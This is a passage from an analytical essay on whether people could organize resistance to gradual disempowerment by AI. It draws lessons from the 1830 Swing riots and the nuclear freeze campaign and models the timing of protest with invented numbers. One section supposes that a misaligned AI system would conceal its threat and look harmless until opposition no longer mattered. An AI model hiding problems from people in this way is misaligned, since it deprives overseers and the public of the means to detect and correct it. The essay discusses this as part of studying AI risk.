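He is right that the two best-known scenarios contain little about organized resistance, and the strikes and data-centre campaigns of recent years are evidence against any forecast that people will generally be passive. But his historical examples, such as the Luddites, all involve people who did resist, so they cannot show how often a disruptive technology provokes resistance. He also grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can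 strengthen the existing order. His argument makes conflict look likely but gives much less reason to think that people would win, and Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people would have lost the means to win.

### Threats that can look harmless

Social movements have mostly faced threats that could not stay hidden. A ministry can keep its plans for a dam secret, but eventually it has to send in bulldozers. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might be able to conceal the threat it poses for longer. If opposition would hinder those goals, the system would have reason to appear helpful and harmless until opposition no longer mattered. Christiano's scenario includes this possibility, since its AI systems gain influence early on mostly by being useful.

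If more capable AI systems would hide problems when they had reason to, the incidents that people see are not a fair sample of the danger. Those incidents would come mainly from systems that were too limited to hide a problem or had no reason to, and a long period without incidents would be little evidence that the more capable systems were safe. This weakens the warning-shot view more than the gradual view, because the warning-shot view depends on people seeing the danger.

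But the system would not control everything people learned about it. It could make mistakes, researchers could test it and examine its inner workings, and an employee could reveal a problem. The surge of support for Pause AI UK in September 2026 followed warnings from researchers. People can also protest things that no system can disguise, such as layoffs or a building next door. These give a movement visible targets, though stopping them would not necessarily reduce the danger from a system that looked harmless.

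### The Swing riots

In 1830, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England broke threshing machines, burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing grain by hand had given them much of their winter work, and a machine could do it with far fewer people.

Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to find out which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were more common in those parishes. Because something else, such as poverty, might have led to riots in places that also happened to have machines, they also compared parishes by their soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best, so it gave farmers a reason to buy a machine regardless of how discontented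 their labourers were. This comparison also indicated that the machines had caused unrest, but it would be misleading if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riot for another reason, such as having more labourers idle in winter.

A threshing machine was an unusually good target. It stood in a nearby barn, everyone knew who owned it, and a few people with hammers could disable it in an evening. An office worker whose employer has bought an AI service has no comparable target, because the model runs in distant data centres and also serves thousands of other employers.

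However, the case does not fit a simple contrast between sudden and gradual harm. Threshing machines had been spreading for decades before 1830, slowly building up a grievance. Other hardships, including two poor harvests, then helped set off the riots. This supports Jedlička's suggestion that a long quiet period can end in sudden unrest.

Caprettini and Voth also found that labourers rioted less where they could get other work, and that the machines had a stronger effect on rioting where enclosure, the fencing-in of common land, had made the poor poorer. On this evidence, people might accept a great deal of automation as long as they had another way to live. That helps explain why Kulveit and colleagues worry about prosperity. A generous public income could remove the reason to revolt while people's influence kept shrinking.

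Few of the labourers could vote, and the authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, many farmers gave up their machines for years. The labourers had some leverage because farmers still needed them for the harvest and had to live among them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze shows that people can mobilize in enormous numbers against a disaster that has not happened. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Two years later the campaign drew about a million people to Central Park.

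No accident or attack had set this off. Nuclear arsenals had existed for more than thirty years, mostly with little protest, but government policy had changed. The Senate never ratified an arms treaty signed in 1979, President Reagan began a large military build-up, and some officials talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. This fits Meyer's observation that the campaign won its widest support when the government was most hawkish.

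Organizers also turned a remote danger into events people could attend and measures they could vote on. Doctors went from city to city describing what one bomb would do to each one. In March 1982, more than 150 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and that November it won in most of the states that held a referendum on it. Each vote gave local groups a date to work towards. The national movement grew partly out of meetings where one more person could make a difference, so people had less reason to free ride.

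The campaign is good evidence against the view that only a warning shot could mobilize people against AI. But Americans had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they did not have to imagine a nuclear explosion from nothing. No equivalent images exist of the danger from advanced AI, and researchers still disagree about what it would look like.

Opponents of nuclear weapons also had two advantages that opponents of AI lack. First, a freeze would not have required most people to give up anything they used in daily life, though it did threaten jobs in the arms industry. Second, two governments controlled nearly all the warheads. A freeze on AI would affect a technology that more than a billion people use, and it would have to bind many companies and several governments.

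Even with these advantages, the campaign did not win a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and Reagan won re-election by a landslide in 1984. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to it.

### Whether an event comes in time

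The labourers of 1830 and the freeze campaigners had very different targets, but both acted while their opponents still depended on them for work or votes. With AI, the main question is whether organizers can create an event that makes a diffuse harm visible while people still have that kind of leverage.

The calculation from the dam town shows why timing matters. Protest makes sense for a group when the expected loss it would prevent (d × L) is greater than the harm it would bring (R). Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's eventual loss from gradual automation is 100 and the harm from protesting is 12. At first they notice only a small part of the loss. Over the years they notice more, but their leverage falls.

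| Year | Loss people perceive | Effect of protest (d) | d × L as perceived | d × L if an event reveals the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |

Without an event, protest never seems worthwhile, even though people eventually see the whole loss. An event in year 0 or year 5 would make it clearly worthwhile, but the same event in year 10 would come too late, as in the closing-window problem but without an announced deadline. By year 15, even a larger disaster would not help much, because protest would have almost no effect.

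People who fear gradual disempowerment expect the public to lose leverage quickly and to notice the harm slowly. Jedlička expects awareness to rise quickly, perhaps ahead of the harm itself. Those who hope for a warning shot hope it will come while people still have leverage. Nobody has measured either trend well, but researchers could. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic procedures still influence results. Researchers could also track how often strikes succeed in occupations where AI can do most of the work.

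Such figures could also help organizers if people agreed in advance on a level that would call for a response. In Weingast's model, a clear line makes it easier for groups to resist together. If unions and parties had pledged to act once labour's share of output fell below 50 percent, for example, the announcement of that figure would give them a definite moment to act, even if the decline had been gradual. But a statistic is less likely to rouse people than visible damage such as a flooded field, and employers would dispute how to calculate it.

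Events with set dates, such as elections, union contract negotiations and votes on AI bills, may be more promising occasions for mobilization. If AI can replace workers in an occupation, a strike there loses its force as soon as employers have the software, but voters can still change a government for at least as long as officials obey election results. Organizers in the occupations most exposed to AI may therefore have only one or two more contracts to negotiate from a strong position before they have to rely on allied voters.
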